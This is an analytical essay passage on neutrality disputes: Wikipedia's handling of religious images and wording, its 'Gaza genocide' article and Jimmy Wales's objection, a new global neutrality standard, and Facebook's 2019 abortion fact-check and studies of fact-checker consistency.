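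Editors kept the paintings and did not adopt the button. Readers who preferred not to see the paintings were still following instructions for changing their personal display settings in 2015, according to The Signpost's *In the media* (2015). Requests for removal were also still common. In 2014 one editor had argued that the paintings were historically inaccurate because Muhammad was "incomparably good-looking". Two days after gunmen attacked the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, a new editor called the images "offensive" and "violent propaganda". An experienced editor replied that Wikipedia is not censored for any group's benefit and that editors had discussed these objections before.

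That second point was reasonable after the 2012 discussion. But the newcomer had taken no part in that discussion, and presumably neither had most of the people who signed the petition. Wikipedia's procedure had been unusually open, with published questions and outside administrators to judge the outcome, and it produced a stable article. The continuing complaints suggest that it persuaded editors much more than it persuaded the readers who objected.

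### "Myth" and the Septuagint

Scholars of religion use "myth" to mean a sacred story, whether or not the story is true, but in everyday English the word means a widespread falsehood. In *WikiProject Religion*, a Signpost interview with editors who work on religious topics, one editor used the scholarly definition to conclude that all religions include mythologies. He added that many people feel uneasy about the word when it refers to their own religion, because they fear readers will take it to mean the stories aren't factual.

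In December 2025, UnHerd (2025) complained more broadly that Wikipedia presents "a specific theology — a secular academic one" as plain description and passes it on to the search engines and AI systems that use its text. Its examples included the label "creation myth" for the Genesis account and the opening of the article on Yahweh, the God of Israel, which calls him an "ancient Semitic weather and war deity".

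The third example was the article on the Septuagint, the ancient Greek translation of the Hebrew Bible. Its introduction states that biblical scholars agree that the translation was made by Jews in the Ptolemaic kingdom, the Greek-ruled state based in Egypt. The traditional account, which credits 72 translators, six from each of the twelve tribes of Israel, appears further down under the label "Jewish legend". UnHerd objects that Wikipedia treats the scholarly account as history and the traditional one as folklore.

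This is the weakest of the three examples. The introduction attributes its claim to biblical scholars, which is the kind of wording that critics of Wikipedia usually ask for. The two accounts also overlap, since the traditional one says the translation was made in Ptolemaic Egypt at the request of King Ptolemy II. Its source is a letter by someone claiming to be an official at Ptolemy's court, and scholars doubt the letter because it contains historical errors and seems to date from a century or so later. Those doubts aren't particularly secular, since Humphrey Hody, who made an influential case against the letter in 1684, was an Anglican theologian.

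A Wikipedia editor quoted in UnHerd makes the same point more generally, saying that mainstream scholarship is defined by its critical method and "what is verifiable historically", not by whether the scholar believes. For example, Anthony Willey, a Mormon who has edited Wikipedia's articles on his church, told Religion News Service that he relies on the historian Richard Bushman, also a Mormon, even where he disagrees with him.

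Answering these objections by pointing to academic sources has two limits. First, academic methods can rule out religious conclusions in advance. Wikipedia defines biblical criticism as studying the Bible "without appealing to the supernatural", so a historian using that method can conclude that a letter is a forgery but not that God inspired the translators. The absence of that conclusion from her work is not evidence against it. Second, scholarship is sometimes thin or divided. Historians disagree a good deal about where the worship of Yahweh came from, so it would be better to attribute "weather and war deity" to named scholars than to state it as fact. Wikipedia has a separate article on God in Judaism, but someone who arrives from a search engine may not know that.

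One way to judge a disputed word like "myth" is to ask what readers would lose without it. If scholars are right that the word implies nothing about truth, replacing it with "sacred story" or "creation narrative" loses very little. Wikipedia already avoids it in the title "Genesis creation narrative" but uses it for a comparable article, "Ancient Egyptian creation myths". Few people worship the Egyptian gods today, so few complain. Either word would be fair if editors used it for both articles.

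### Describing, judging and obeying

An encyclopedia can do three different things with a religious belief or rule, and people in these disputes often argued as if all three were the same.

| | The rule against picturing Muhammad | The creation account in Genesis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Describing | "Many Muslims believe that nobody should picture Muhammad." | "Many Jews and Christians believe that God created the world." |
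| Judging | "Picturing Muhammad is wrong," or "The rule is mere superstition." | "God created the world," or "God had nothing to do with it." |
| Obeying | Removing the paintings because the rule forbids them | Writing "G-d", as some observant Jews do |

Neutrality can require accurate description, including of disagreements among believers. Willey started editing because the article on Mormons concentrated on polygamy, which the church gave up in 1890, and said little about what Mormons believe. He fixed the description by adding material. ALM scientist's due-weight argument is also about description, even though acting on it would please people who want the rule obeyed.

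Neutrality can also require editors to withhold judgment where evidence can't settle the matter. One editor in the Signpost interview recommended "side-stepping the unanswerable questions" and reporting what each group believes. This advice doesn't cover claims that evidence can test, such as the claim, from one reading of Genesis, that the Earth is a few thousand years old.

Neutrality can't require Wikipedia to obey religious rules, because the rules conflict and many are meant to bind everyone. A Muslim who thinks nobody may picture Muhammad could reply that displaying a painting of him already amounts to a judgment against the rule. He is right that Wikipedia acts as if the rule didn't bind it. But Wikipedia treats other religions' rules the same way, and an editor can decline to follow a rule without telling readers it is false.

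Editors may still accommodate a religious rule out of courtesy. Bahá'ís avoid displaying images of their founder, Bahá'u'lláh, outside a setting of veneration, and Wikipedia's article on him included a photograph. By 2008 editors had agreed to move it to the bottom of the page and add a note near the top, which let readers avoid the photograph without removing any information. The hide button that editors did not adopt in 2012 would have done much the same for Muslims, and it is hard to see why they should not get the same courtesy.

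## Wikipedia's "Gaza genocide" article, 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, the English Wikipedia's article "Gaza genocide" opened by defining its subject, without attribution, as the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" in Gaza by Israel. Jimmy Wales asked editors to change the sentence, and they refused. By then, editors had spent years replacing attributed claims with plain statements on subjects like homeopathy. Clinical trials can test claims about homeopathy, but not claims about what a government intended during a war.

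### How the title changed

An editor created the article in December 2023 under the title "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza". In 2024 editors considered renaming it "Gaza genocide question", "Gaza genocide accusation" or "Gaza genocide", according to Jewish Journal. They argued about which term reliable sources used most and whether scholars agreed that it was a genocide. To help settle this, they compiled a survey of expert opinion and posted it on the article's talk page. Editors chose "Gaza genocide" that July.

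The Algemeiner's *Wikipedia Editors Vote to Accuse Israel of Genocide During Ongoing Hamas War* (2024) reports that opponents objected because Wikipedia had dropped "allegations" from the title about Israel but kept it in "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Hamas attack on Israel". The title of the article on the Hamas attack still began with "Allegations" in late 2026. Different titles don't prove bias, because the same test can give different results if scholars agree more about one case than the other. But editors can only claim to have used the same test if they surveyed experts as carefully for the Hamas attack as they did for Gaza.

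Editors also debated whether to add Gaza to Wikipedia's list of genocides. Opponents said the claim was too disputed to state as fact, especially while a case was before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states. Jewish Journal reports that the volunteer who judged the discussion ruled for inclusion on the strength of the arguments and wrote that "it's not close". He discarded the argument that scholars had not yet reached a conclusion.

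### The lock and Wales's statement

On 28 October 2025, after another round of edit warring, the administrator ScottishFinnishRadish locked the article so that only administrators could change it. *Wikipedia co-founder joins editing conflict over the Gaza genocide page*, a report from The Verge, says the lock was to last until 4 November or until editors had resolved their disputes. A notice on the page said the lock was "not an endorsement of the current version", according to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*.

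Several news outlets reported that Wales had locked the page. Bri, Oltrepier and Smallbones (2025) corrected them in *Jimbo's book, an argument about genocide, and a train of shame*, pointing out that Wales no longer had an administrator's powers and joined the discussion only on 2 November. He was promoting a book about trust at the time. In a CNN interview that aired on 3 November, Walter Isaacson read him the article's opening, and Wales called it "one of the worst Wikipedia entries I've seen in a very long time".

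He wrote on the talk page that the article presented a "highly contested" claim in Wikipedia's own voice and needed immediate correction. He suggested that a neutral article would begin with the statement that "Multiple governments, NGOs, and legal bodies have described or rejected" the genocide label. Gizmodo's *Wikipedia Article on Gaza Genocide Locked Over Alleged Bias* gives the proposal in full. He also asked editors to separate what had happened in Gaza, including the number of casualties, from its legal description. He said he was writing in a personal capacity, and the Wikimedia Foundation's spokesperson described him as "one of hundreds of thousands of editors".

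Some editors thanked him. Many more seem to have been annoyed, partly because they had already done so much work on the question. One replied that the article reflected dozens of hours of discussion and "RfCs galore", meaning formal requests for comment from other editors. Another wrote, "Show your homework and argue your position", and reminded him that he was "just an editor" (Wilmot, 2026, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*). Pirate Wires, an outlet often hostile to Wikipedia, reported that editors had referred him for disciplinary action.

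In December, 42 advocacy groups accused Wales and Larry Sanger, who had also criticised the article, of attempted censorship and genocide denial. In a letter published by CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights group, they said Wales was unfit to comment, citing his description of himself as "a strong supporter of Israel" and a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University. Readers of his statement had good reason to want to know about both. But neither affects whether his argument about attribution is right, and the signatories had strong views on the war too.

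### Governments against scholars

Wales bases his argument on the rule that Wikipedia should not state a seriously contested claim as fact. The editor Hemiauchenia asked him why the views of "the largely impartial UN and human rights scholars" should count the same as those of partisan governments and commentators. According to a draft article on The Signpost's website, which Wales said might misrepresent his views, he answered, "Because that's what neutrality demands." He wrote that major governments, analysts and NGOs were debating the issue, and that Wikipedians should document that debate without taking sides.

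The editors answered that neutrality means due weight. NationofChange's *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry* (2025) quotes one of them, Cortador, who wrote that Wikipedia has never treated all voices as equal. If it did, he said, its article on the Earth would have to say that the planet's shape was under debate. On this view, the relevant sources are scholars, UN investigators and human rights organisations, and an official denial doesn't make their conclusion an open question.

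In the Foundation's guidance for researchers, Johnson and colleagues explain that a government source can be biased and still be highly reliable about that government's own position. Editors can apply this distinction to Israel's foreign ministry, which is an excellent source for the fact that Israel denies committing genocide but a much weaker one for whether Israel committed it.

Cortador's comparison is less helpful. It shows that Wikipedia doesn't give every view equal space, which Wales could accept. But no geographer thinks the Earth is flat, while some historians and lawyers who specialize in genocide reject the label for Gaza.

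Wales could have made a better argument by focusing less on governments and more on news organisations. In 2025, Reuters, the BBC and most other large news organisations still attributed the word "genocide" to the people who used it. Wikipedia editors consider these organisations reliable, and on many other subjects they use their reporting to decide what an article can state as fact.

His proposed sentence is also unclear, whichever side is right. From "described or rejected", readers can't tell which bodies described the war as genocide and which rejected the description, or how much weight each view should get. They could think that UN investigators had rejected the label, or that opinion was evenly split within each group.

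### How the opening reads now

The article's first sentence was unchanged in December 2025, and in late 2026 it still defined the Gaza genocide as ongoing, intentional and systematic destruction. Further down, the introduction also says that Israel and its supporters deny that its actions are genocide, and that some academics and countries challenge a growing consensus among scholars. The words about Israel's denial link to an article called "Gaza genocide denial".

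The introduction also has two smaller changes. It now says that various bodies have recognised the genocide "in either a legal or scholarly sense", which implies that the word has more than one meaning. It also lists governments among those who recognise it, whereas the version that Wales criticised listed only UN bodies, human rights groups, scholars and other experts. It is hard to see why governments' agreement should count if they are too partisan for their denials to count.

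### What each body concluded

The 1948 Genocide Convention defines genocide as any of five acts, such as killing members of a group or preventing births within it, committed with "intent to destroy, in whole or in part" a national, ethnic, racial or religious group "as such". Most of the argument over whether this definition applies to Gaza is about intent.

- **UN Commission of Inquiry.** In September 2025 this panel concluded that Israel had committed four of the five acts with the required intent. The UN Human Rights Council set it up, but it is independent and doesn't speak for the UN as a whole. Israel's foreign ministry called the findings "fake" and accused the panel of "serving as Hamas proxies".
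- **International Association of Genocide Scholars.** At about the same time this body of some 500 members passed a resolution that Israel's actions met the Convention's definition. Israel rejected it, and critics within the association complained that fewer than a third of the members had voted.
- **Human rights organisations.** Amnesty International concluded in December 2024 that Israel was committing genocide, and the Israeli group B'Tselem did so in July 2025. Israel rejects both findings.
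- **International Court of Justice.** The court has not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide. In January 2024, in the case that South Africa had brought, it ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts.
- **International Criminal Court.** This separate court, which tries individuals, issued warrants in November 2024 for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the former defence minister Yoav Gallant. The charges are war crimes and crimes against humanity and don't include genocide. Israel denies them and disputes the court's jurisdiction.

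People who reject the genocide label also disagree with each other. Gizmodo points out that some regard Gaza as a war like others with heavy casualties, while others, including the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert, have accused Israel of war crimes but not of genocide. The historians Norman Goda and Jeffrey Herf have argued that Israel aimed to destroy Hamas, not the Palestinians. Omer Bartov, an Israeli-American historian of the Holocaust, was unconvinced in late 2023 that Israel was committing genocide but had concluded by 2025 that it was.

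### Whose disagreement counts

Wales and the editors agreed that Wikipedia shouldn't state a seriously contested claim as fact. They disagreed about who has to contest a claim before it counts as seriously contested, and each answer would lead to a different article.

| Whose disagreement counts | Where they stood in late 2026 | An opening that would follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States | Divided. Turkey, Brazil and South Africa call it genocide, Israel, the United States and Germany reject the term, and France and Australia leave it to the courts. | "Governments disagree about whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza." |
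| Courts | No ruling on the question | "Israel is accused of genocide in Gaza in a case before the International Court of Justice." |
| Scholars and investigators | Mostly in agreement that it is genocide, with some dissent | "Most genocide scholars have concluded that Israel committed genocide in Gaza," or the present opening |
| The public | Divided within and between countries | "People disagree about whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza." |

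**States.** The Armenian genocide is a useful test of whether governments' positions should decide Wikipedia's wording. Turkey denies it and fewer than 40 states have formally recognised it, but Wikipedia states it as fact because historians overwhelmingly do. Anyone who wants governments to decide the wording about Gaza has to explain why they don't decide the wording about Armenia. One reply is that historians have had a century and large archives to study the Armenian case, while the research on Gaza is recent and much of the evidence about Israeli decisions is still secret. That is reasonable, but it relies on how settled the scholarship is rather than on what governments recognise.

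One reason to wait for a court is that judges hear both sides and follow known rules of evidence. Newspapers similarly call a suspect an "alleged" murderer until the trial is over. But a ruling may not come before 2029. The ICJ extended the deadline for Israel's main written defence to 12 March 2026, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin Issue 3* (2025), and other states are still joining the case. Paraguay, whose government rejects the accusation, filed a declaration in March 2026, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026).

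The ICJ also sets a high standard for proving intent. It first held a state responsible for committing genocide in November 2026, when it ruled against Myanmar over the Rohingya, seven years after The Gambia brought the case. If the court finds that South Africa hasn't proved its claim, the ruling will settle Israel's legal liability, but it won't oblige historians who use a broader definition of genocide to change their minds.

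**Scholars and investigators** are the pool that best fits Wikipedia's due-weight rule, but someone still has to decide which experts to count, and genocide specialists, international lawyers and military historians may reach different conclusions. The editors' list also groups scholars with human rights organisations, which campaign as well as investigate. Posting the survey on the talk page was a good response, because critics can check whom the editors left out.

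The other problem is how large a majority has to be before Wikipedia drops the attribution. The table gives two openings for this pool because choosing it doesn't settle the wording. An article could say that most genocide scholars have reached this conclusion, that some dissent and that Israel rejects it. All of that would be accurate whichever pool a reader trusts, but an editor who considers the question settled would object that it makes a fact look like an opinion. Whether that objection succeeds depends on how serious the remaining dissent is, which neither Wales nor the editors he quoted and answered discussed much.

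In an August 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, half of US voters said they thought Israel was committing genocide, and 35% said it wasn't. Most Israeli Jews reject the charge, but in many Muslim countries few people do. Because opinion differs by country, an encyclopedia that followed it would have to choose which country's public to follow. Public opinion still matters for the article's legitimacy, because readers who reject its first sentence may not trust the rest.

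### A legal, factual and moral word

Much of the difficulty comes from the word "genocide". People who use it make a factual claim about what soldiers and officials did, such as killing civilians or blocking food, and a legal claim that these acts and the intent behind them meet the Genocide Convention's definition. They also express condemnation, since many people regard genocide as the worst of all crimes.

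These parts need different evidence. By November 2026 the recorded number of people killed directly in Gaza was about 74,700. Two people can agree on that figure and on the extent of the famine but disagree about intent, or agree about intent as well but use different definitions of genocide. Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word in the 1940s, had a broader idea of it than the one states later accepted in the Genocide Convention, and some scholars still use broader definitions. Two people might also agree on everything that happened and still argue about using the word, because one thinks it will help to stop the war and the other thinks it likens Israelis to Nazis.

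Wales's suggestion to separate conduct and casualties from legal description therefore deserved more attention than his sentence did. Editors could state the deaths, the hunger and the destroyed hospitals as fact, with good sources, and then say who has concluded that they amount to genocide. The editors could answer that a commission of inquiry and many scholars have already examined the legal question, so it is no longer only a matter of opinion. But readers who disagreed about the word would at least get the facts first.

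### Pressure from both sides

The editors were under considerable outside pressure. Two House Republicans had opened an investigation that sought the identities of anonymous editors who had criticised Israel, according to NationofChange. One editor, Darouet, accused Wales of bringing political pressure to the talk page and asking editors "to betray scholarship". Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) suggests that outsiders care so much partly because AI chatbots get much of their information from Wikipedia.

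Only accounts with at least 500 edits and 30 days' standing can normally edit articles about the conflict. This rule keeps out fake accounts and organised newcomers, but it also means most people who object to the opening have no vote on it. In January 2025 the Arbitration Committee also barred eight editors from the topic for misconduct, six on the pro-Palestinian side and two on the pro-Israeli side.

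A year later neither side was satisfied. *Damage Done*, an October 2026 report from the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, says that bias still shapes Wikipedia and that nobody has reviewed the work of editors it has banned. Tech for Palestine's *Israel Is Attacking Wikipedia*, published in November 2026, describes twenty years of pro-Israel attacks on the site. Both groups would probably have complained about any version of the article, so their complaints are little evidence that this one is about right or that it is biased.

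### A standard for every Wikipedia

Wales said in his statement that he had been leading a working group on neutrality. The Wikimedia Foundation had announced the group in March 2025, promising to bring together editors, trustees, researchers and advisers to look at common standards for all language editions. JPxG, Oltrepier and HaeB write in *WMF to explore "common standards" for NPOV policies* that the Foundation had never tried to drive a review of a core content policy across all languages. They asked whether the standards would be compulsory, and a staff member replied but did not answer the question.

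Some editors worried about central control. One commented that each Wikipedia's independence protects it, and that giving power to a single institution would make the whole project easier to capture. The Croatian Wikipedia counts against this view, since a small group captured it while it was running its own affairs.

The group published its text in June 2026. Risker explains in *A global standard for Neutral Point of View* that the standard is meant mainly for small and young Wikipedias, many of which had no policy of their own or only linked to the long and complicated English one. It is three short paragraphs long. Under it, articles should be "impartial and objective" and reflect the range of knowledge in reliable published sources. The standard is "not negotiable", and editors can't override it by consensus. Wikipedias can meet it by writing a policy, providing guidelines or referring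 to the standard.

This seems useful for a small Wikipedia with a few dozen volunteers, but it would not have helped with the "Gaza genocide" article. The text doesn't mention due weight or attribution and doesn't explain how to tell when a claim is contested, so Wales and Hemiauchenia could both have cited it. Risker says English Wikipedia's editors "don't have to do a thing" to comply.

Editors could discuss the proposal from 17 June to 15 July. Replying to Risker's article, the editor ToBeFree argued that there is no neutral point of view, that consensus often turns into a vote and that votes come out differently on different Wikipedias. He found it ironic that a text open for discussion claimed to be exempt from consensus. The Gaza dispute supports his practical point, since Wales quoted a very similar clause in the English policy and the Gaza article's opening did not change.

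### Telling researchers how to measure neutrality

The Foundation also drafted guidance in 2025 for researchers who study Wikipedia's neutrality. Heather Ford, who has studied Wikipedia for more than 15 years, criticised the draft in an article republished by UTS, her university in Sydney. She said it treated Wikipedia's definition of neutrality as the only valid one and presented open questions as settled, including whether articles become more neutral over time. She also objected to its instructions to researchers to share their results with Wikipedia's community and to communicate "in ways that strengthen Wikipedia".

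Researchers can ignore the guidance, but Ford argues that the Foundation's preferences can still influence which studies happen, because it decides whom it funds, whose work it promotes and who gets internal data.

Johnson and colleagues partly met her first objection in the version they published that October. They acknowledge that "neutral" and "bias" mean different things in different fields and say that they don't try to list every way to study the subject. They changed less in response to her second objection. They still cite research that found bias on US political topics fell over the English Wikipedia's first ten years, though they also warn that neutrality is hard to achieve in a continuing controversy.

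Ford's first objection matters most for an article like this one. Johnson and colleagues say, correctly, that nobody can measure an article's bias without a baseline, and they recommend using the views found in reliable sources. A researcher who used that baseline for Gaza, and counted mainly scholars and UN investigators, would probably find the article close to neutral, except perhaps for the missing attribution. A researcher who used governments' positions would find it heavily slanted. Even if both worked carefully and reported their numbers honestly, their choice of baseline would already have decided most of the dispute between Wales and the editors.

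## Facebook's fact-checkers: the 2019 abortion dispute and the end of the US programme

A bad rating from Facebook's fact-checkers reduced the number of people who saw a post, whereas Wikipedia's editors can't limit who sees an account published elsewhere. In August 2019 the fact-checkers gave a bad rating to two videos claiming that abortion is never medically necessary. Twelve days later four US senators demanded a correction, and Facebook removed the fact-check the same day.

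### Ratings and penalties

Facebook's owner, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, began working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. American partners had to be certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which belongs to the Poynter Institute, a journalism non-profit. Facebook's software picked out suspicious posts, using signals such as comments expressing disbelief. Fact-checkers chose from these or found their own, investigated, and gave each post a rating.

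The definitions below come from the 2024 version of Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, and the consequences come from the 2025 version of its *How fact-checking works*.

| Rating | When it applies | What Meta does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False | The content has no basis in fact | Adds a notice and cuts the post's reach sharply |
| Altered | Someone has edited an image, video or recording in a misleading way | The same |
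| Partly false | Some of the facts are wrong | Adds a notice and cuts reach by less |
| Missing context | The content implies a false claim without stating it | Adds a notice and stops recommending the post |
| Satire or True | | Attaches the fact-checker's article, with no penalty |

Meta further penalises Pages that repeatedly share posts rated False or Altered. Under its *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2025), it ranks all their posts lower for 90 days and stops them from advertising or earning money.

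Meta's definition of Partly False covers opinions that rest on false information. A post that only calls abortion wrong contains no fact to check, but one calling for a ban on the grounds that abortion causes breast cancer could get that rating.

The fact-checkers rated the content, while Meta wrote the rating categories and chose the penalties. Meta and its critics have often failed to distinguish clearly between these roles.

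### The rating of 30 August 2019

Live Action, an American anti-abortion group, had more than 3 million Facebook followers at the time. One of its two videos showed a speech by its founder, Lila Rose. In the other, Kendra Kolb, a doctor who treats newborns, made a similar case.

The fact-check was Science Feedback's *Lila Rose claim that “abortion is never medically necessary” is inaccurate*. Health Feedback, its medical arm, had asked obstetricians to assess the claim. Rose had suggested that doctors could deliver the baby early if the mother was in danger. The obstetricians replied that this saves both lives only if the fetus is old enough to survive, generally after about 24 weeks. Before that, ending the pregnancy may be the only way to save the woman. They also cited Savita Halappanavar, who died in Ireland after her waters broke at 17 weeks and doctors refused to end her pregnancy.

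Facebook put a link to the fact-check beside the videos. BuzzFeed News reported that Live Action said more than 2,000 of its followers had received a notice about the rating. Facebook also told the group that its page's distribution was reduced "because of repeated sharing of false news".

Two of the reviewing doctors had ties to abortion-rights groups. Daniel Grossman, a professor in San Francisco, sat on the board of the NARAL Pro-Choice America Foundation, and Robyn Schickler was a fellow of Physicians for Reproductive Health. They were the only named reviewers when Facebook penalised Live Action, and readers of the fact-check didn't know about their ties. Science Feedback later added comments from a third reviewer, Alexis Shub of the University of Melbourne, on 11 September.

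The senators' letter, which Senator Josh Hawley's office published in *Senators Hawley, Cruz, Cramer, and Braun Blast Facebook for Censoring Pro-Life Content* (2019), focused on this. The senators pointed out that the IFCN's own code forbids its members to take policy positions on the issues they check. They also quoted Schickler's written comment that "all reasons for deciding to seek abortion care are valid". This was a moral verdict that had no place in a medical fact-check, and it was the senators' best evidence.

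Facebook removed the fact-check on 11 September, the day of the letter, and said it would stay down while the IFCN investigated. According to TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, Hawley later met Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, and told reporters that Zuckerberg had admitted a mistake, a claim that rests only on Hawley's account.

### The review's findings on accuracy and disclosure

The IFCN sent Science Feedback a questionnaire and brought in an outside assessor, Sarphan Uzunoglu, who taught journalism at the Lebanese American University and had never campaigned on either side of the abortion issue. The IFCN published its conclusions at the end of September.

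The IFCN upheld the fact-check on accuracy, concluding that its findings rested on public scientific evidence and that Live Action's claim was false. Uzunoglu isn't a doctor, so his agreement adds little on the medicine, but medical bodies offer better support. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists had taken the same position in 2012. The European Society of Cardiology advises serious consideration of abortion for women with pulmonary arterial hypertension, a disease of the lung's arteries that kills 30 to 56% of those who become pregnant.

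The reviewers overreached with one example. Schickler had cited severe vomiting in pregnancy, and Science Feedback later added a note that cases bad enough to require an abortion are extremely rare with modern care.

The IFCN ruled that the fact-checkers' failure to tell readers about the two doctors' positions and role in the check "fell short of the standards required of IFCN signatories". Science Feedback added the affiliations and deleted Schickler's sentence about reasons for abortion, but kept the verdict.

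These findings are compatible, since a statement can be true even if the person making it has an undisclosed interest. But the interest gives outsiders less reason to believe the statement, which matters because most Facebook users can't assess obstetric evidence themselves.

The IFCN also cleared Science Feedback of bias in choosing what to check, after Uzunoglu examined how it selected this claim and its last ten fact-checks. Ten fact-checks are too few to reveal anything but a very strong slant. The IFCN was also not fully independent, because it had certified Science Feedback. One reader commented under the findings that the IFCN had investigated this complaint publicly while staying quiet about his complaints against PolitiFact, a fact-checker that Poynter owns.

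Live Action got a hearing under the fact-checkers' own rules and partly won. But Facebook acted within hours of a letter from four senators, before the IFCN had examined anything. A small page with the same complaint would probably have waited much longer.

### Two meanings of "abortion"

Much of the dispute was about the definition of abortion. In her speech, Rose defined it as the "direct and intentional killing" of an embryo or fetus. Science Feedback defined it as a procedure to end a pregnancy and accused Rose of changing the definition to exclude every case that would prove her wrong.

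In National Catholic Register's *Fact-Checking Facebook*, several anti-abortion doctors defended Rose's usage. Donna Harrison, who led an association of anti-abortion obstetricians, acknowledged that doctors must sometimes deliver a baby too early for it to survive. She called these deliveries "previable separations" and said their purpose is to save both patients if possible. More than 1,000 physicians had signed the 2012 Dublin Declaration, which draws the same line between abortion and treatment that results in the loss of the fetus.

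Harrison and the fact-checkers agreed that some pregnancies have to end before the fetus could survive outside the womb, which is the fact a patient most needs to know. Their disagreement depends on how abortion is defined.

| Meaning of "abortion" | What "never medically necessary" then claims | What evidence can settle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ending a pregnancy before the fetus can survive | No woman ever needs this to save her life | All of it, and the claim is false |
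| Ending it by a method that kills the fetus directly | Delivering the fetus is always at least as safe for her | Most of it, by comparing the methods in similar patients |
| Ending it with the aim that the fetus should die | Saving her never requires anyone to want that | Very little, because the claim is mainly about intentions |

Harrison complained that the fact-checkers had given no example where killing the fetus was better than delivering it, but they had partly answered her. Grossman wrote that abortion would be the fastest and safest option in an emergency at 20 weeks, and Science Feedback linked to a doctor's explanation of why a caesarean can be more dangerous. Harrison could still reply that doctors can also induce labour, and the fact-check didn't compare the methods in any detail.

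Rose's definition of abortion has some basis in law, so the charge that she invented it for convenience is too strong. Texas law, for example, doesn't count removing an ectopic pregnancy (one outside the womb) as an abortion, which matches what she said in her speech. But the same law bans abortion with an exception for life-threatening conditions, which would be pointless if ending a pregnancy to save the woman were never an abortion. Most people who scrolled past a video titled "Abortion is NEVER Medically Necessary" would have understood "abortion" in that broader sense, so the rating was right about the message they were likely to take away.

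It was less fair to Kolb, who had said explicitly that some necessary treatments cause the loss of the baby and that she didn't call them abortions. The Missing Context rating might have suited her video better, but Facebook didn't introduce it until August 2020, according to Rappler.

A more useful verdict would have stated as fact that doctors sometimes have to end a pregnancy before the fetus can survive, and added that some anti-abortion doctors don't call this abortion. Harrison could have accepted nearly all of that. It would still have left open whether a doctor's intention makes a moral difference, but no rating could decide that question, which Catholic theologians have debated for centuries.

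### How often fact-checkers agree

If fact-checkers' ratings depended on their politics, different organisations should often reach different verdicts on the same claim. Three studies have looked for such disagreement. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with *The Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023) compared PolitiFact with Snopes, using software to match claims. *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates* (Lelo) studied five Brazilian organisations during the 2022 presidential campaign. The counts for Lim and Lelo are from *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025).

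| Study | Claims checked more than once | Same verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lim | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Lelo | 142 | 97 (68%) |

The percentages are nearly the same, but Lelo reported a widespread lack of consistency and the Snopes comparison reported high agreement. The raw percentages aren't enough to tell which conclusion is right, partly because fact-checkers rate most claims false. Two organisations that each called 80% of claims false at random would agree at least 64% of the time.

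In the Snopes comparison, 228 pairs of ratings differed, but only one was a real conflict. The researchers put 98 down to different rating scales and 59 to differences in focus. In another 57, the software had matched different claims, and in 13 Snopes had found a claim unproven while PolitiFact ruled on it. The conflict was over a claim about what Ben Carson, a Republican politician, had proposed. He had written that anyone involved in voter fraud should lose their citizenship and be deported. As with "abortion", the fact-checkers disagreed over the meaning of a word. Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took it to mean any American, so they gave the claim opposite ratings.

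One conflict in 749 is impressive, but the researchers classified the disagreements themselves, and a stricter reader might count some differences in focus as real conflicts. Lim found that fact-checkers agreed well on outright falsehoods but less well on statements in the ambiguous middle of the scale, where many political claims fall.

None of this tests whether fact-checkers choose claims fairly. A fact-checker could rate every claim correctly and still mislead readers by checking mostly one party. Altuncu and colleagues found that about 6% of the 118,112 claims in their collection overlapped with a claim that another organisation had checked. Fact-checkers also look mainly for falsehoods. Using the same collection, *Fact-check?* (2026) calculated that they had rated 8% of claims true. Looking for falsehoods is sensible for an organisation with a small staff, but it means that people whose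 posts are checked will mostly hear that they are wrong.

### Whether political claims can be checked

Political scientists have also argued about whether fact-checkers should judge political claims. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers for giving a single rating to statements that contain several facts and for rating predictions of future events. They attributed these practices to a mistaken belief that facts are unambiguous and so leave no room for honest political debate.

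Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, answered that they had generalised too much, partly by drawing examples from organisations that didn't check facts regularly or consistently. She presented evidence that fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent, and argued that they remain useful as long as politicians engage in unambiguous deception.

Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, replied that fact-checkers might agree because they share political views. He also accused Amazeen of ignoring the difference between facts anyone can verify and contestable claims about the future or causation.

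Uscinski is right that agreement alone proves little, as the Croatian Wikipedia showed. Grossman and Schickler also agreed with each other, and both had ties to abortion-rights groups. The objection is much weaker when fact-checkers with different politics reach the same verdict.

His distinction between kinds of claims also supports the fact-checkers more than he seems to acknowledge. Nobody can check today whether a tax cut will create a million jobs, but "abortion is never medically necessary" is a universal claim about medicine, so a single well-documented case can refute it once the meaning of "abortion" is fixed. Uscinski and Butler's complaint about bundling several facts together applies better here, because the single rating covered a claim about survival at different stages of pregnancy, a claim about ectopic pregnancies and a definition, and only some of these were false.

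### Warning labels and people who distrust them

Live Action's supporters had no reason to trust a label from people they saw as opponents, but such labels can still change what people believe. *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024) pooled 21 experiments in which 14,133 participants judged true and false news posts. Some saw no labels, while others saw warnings on a high proportion of the false posts.

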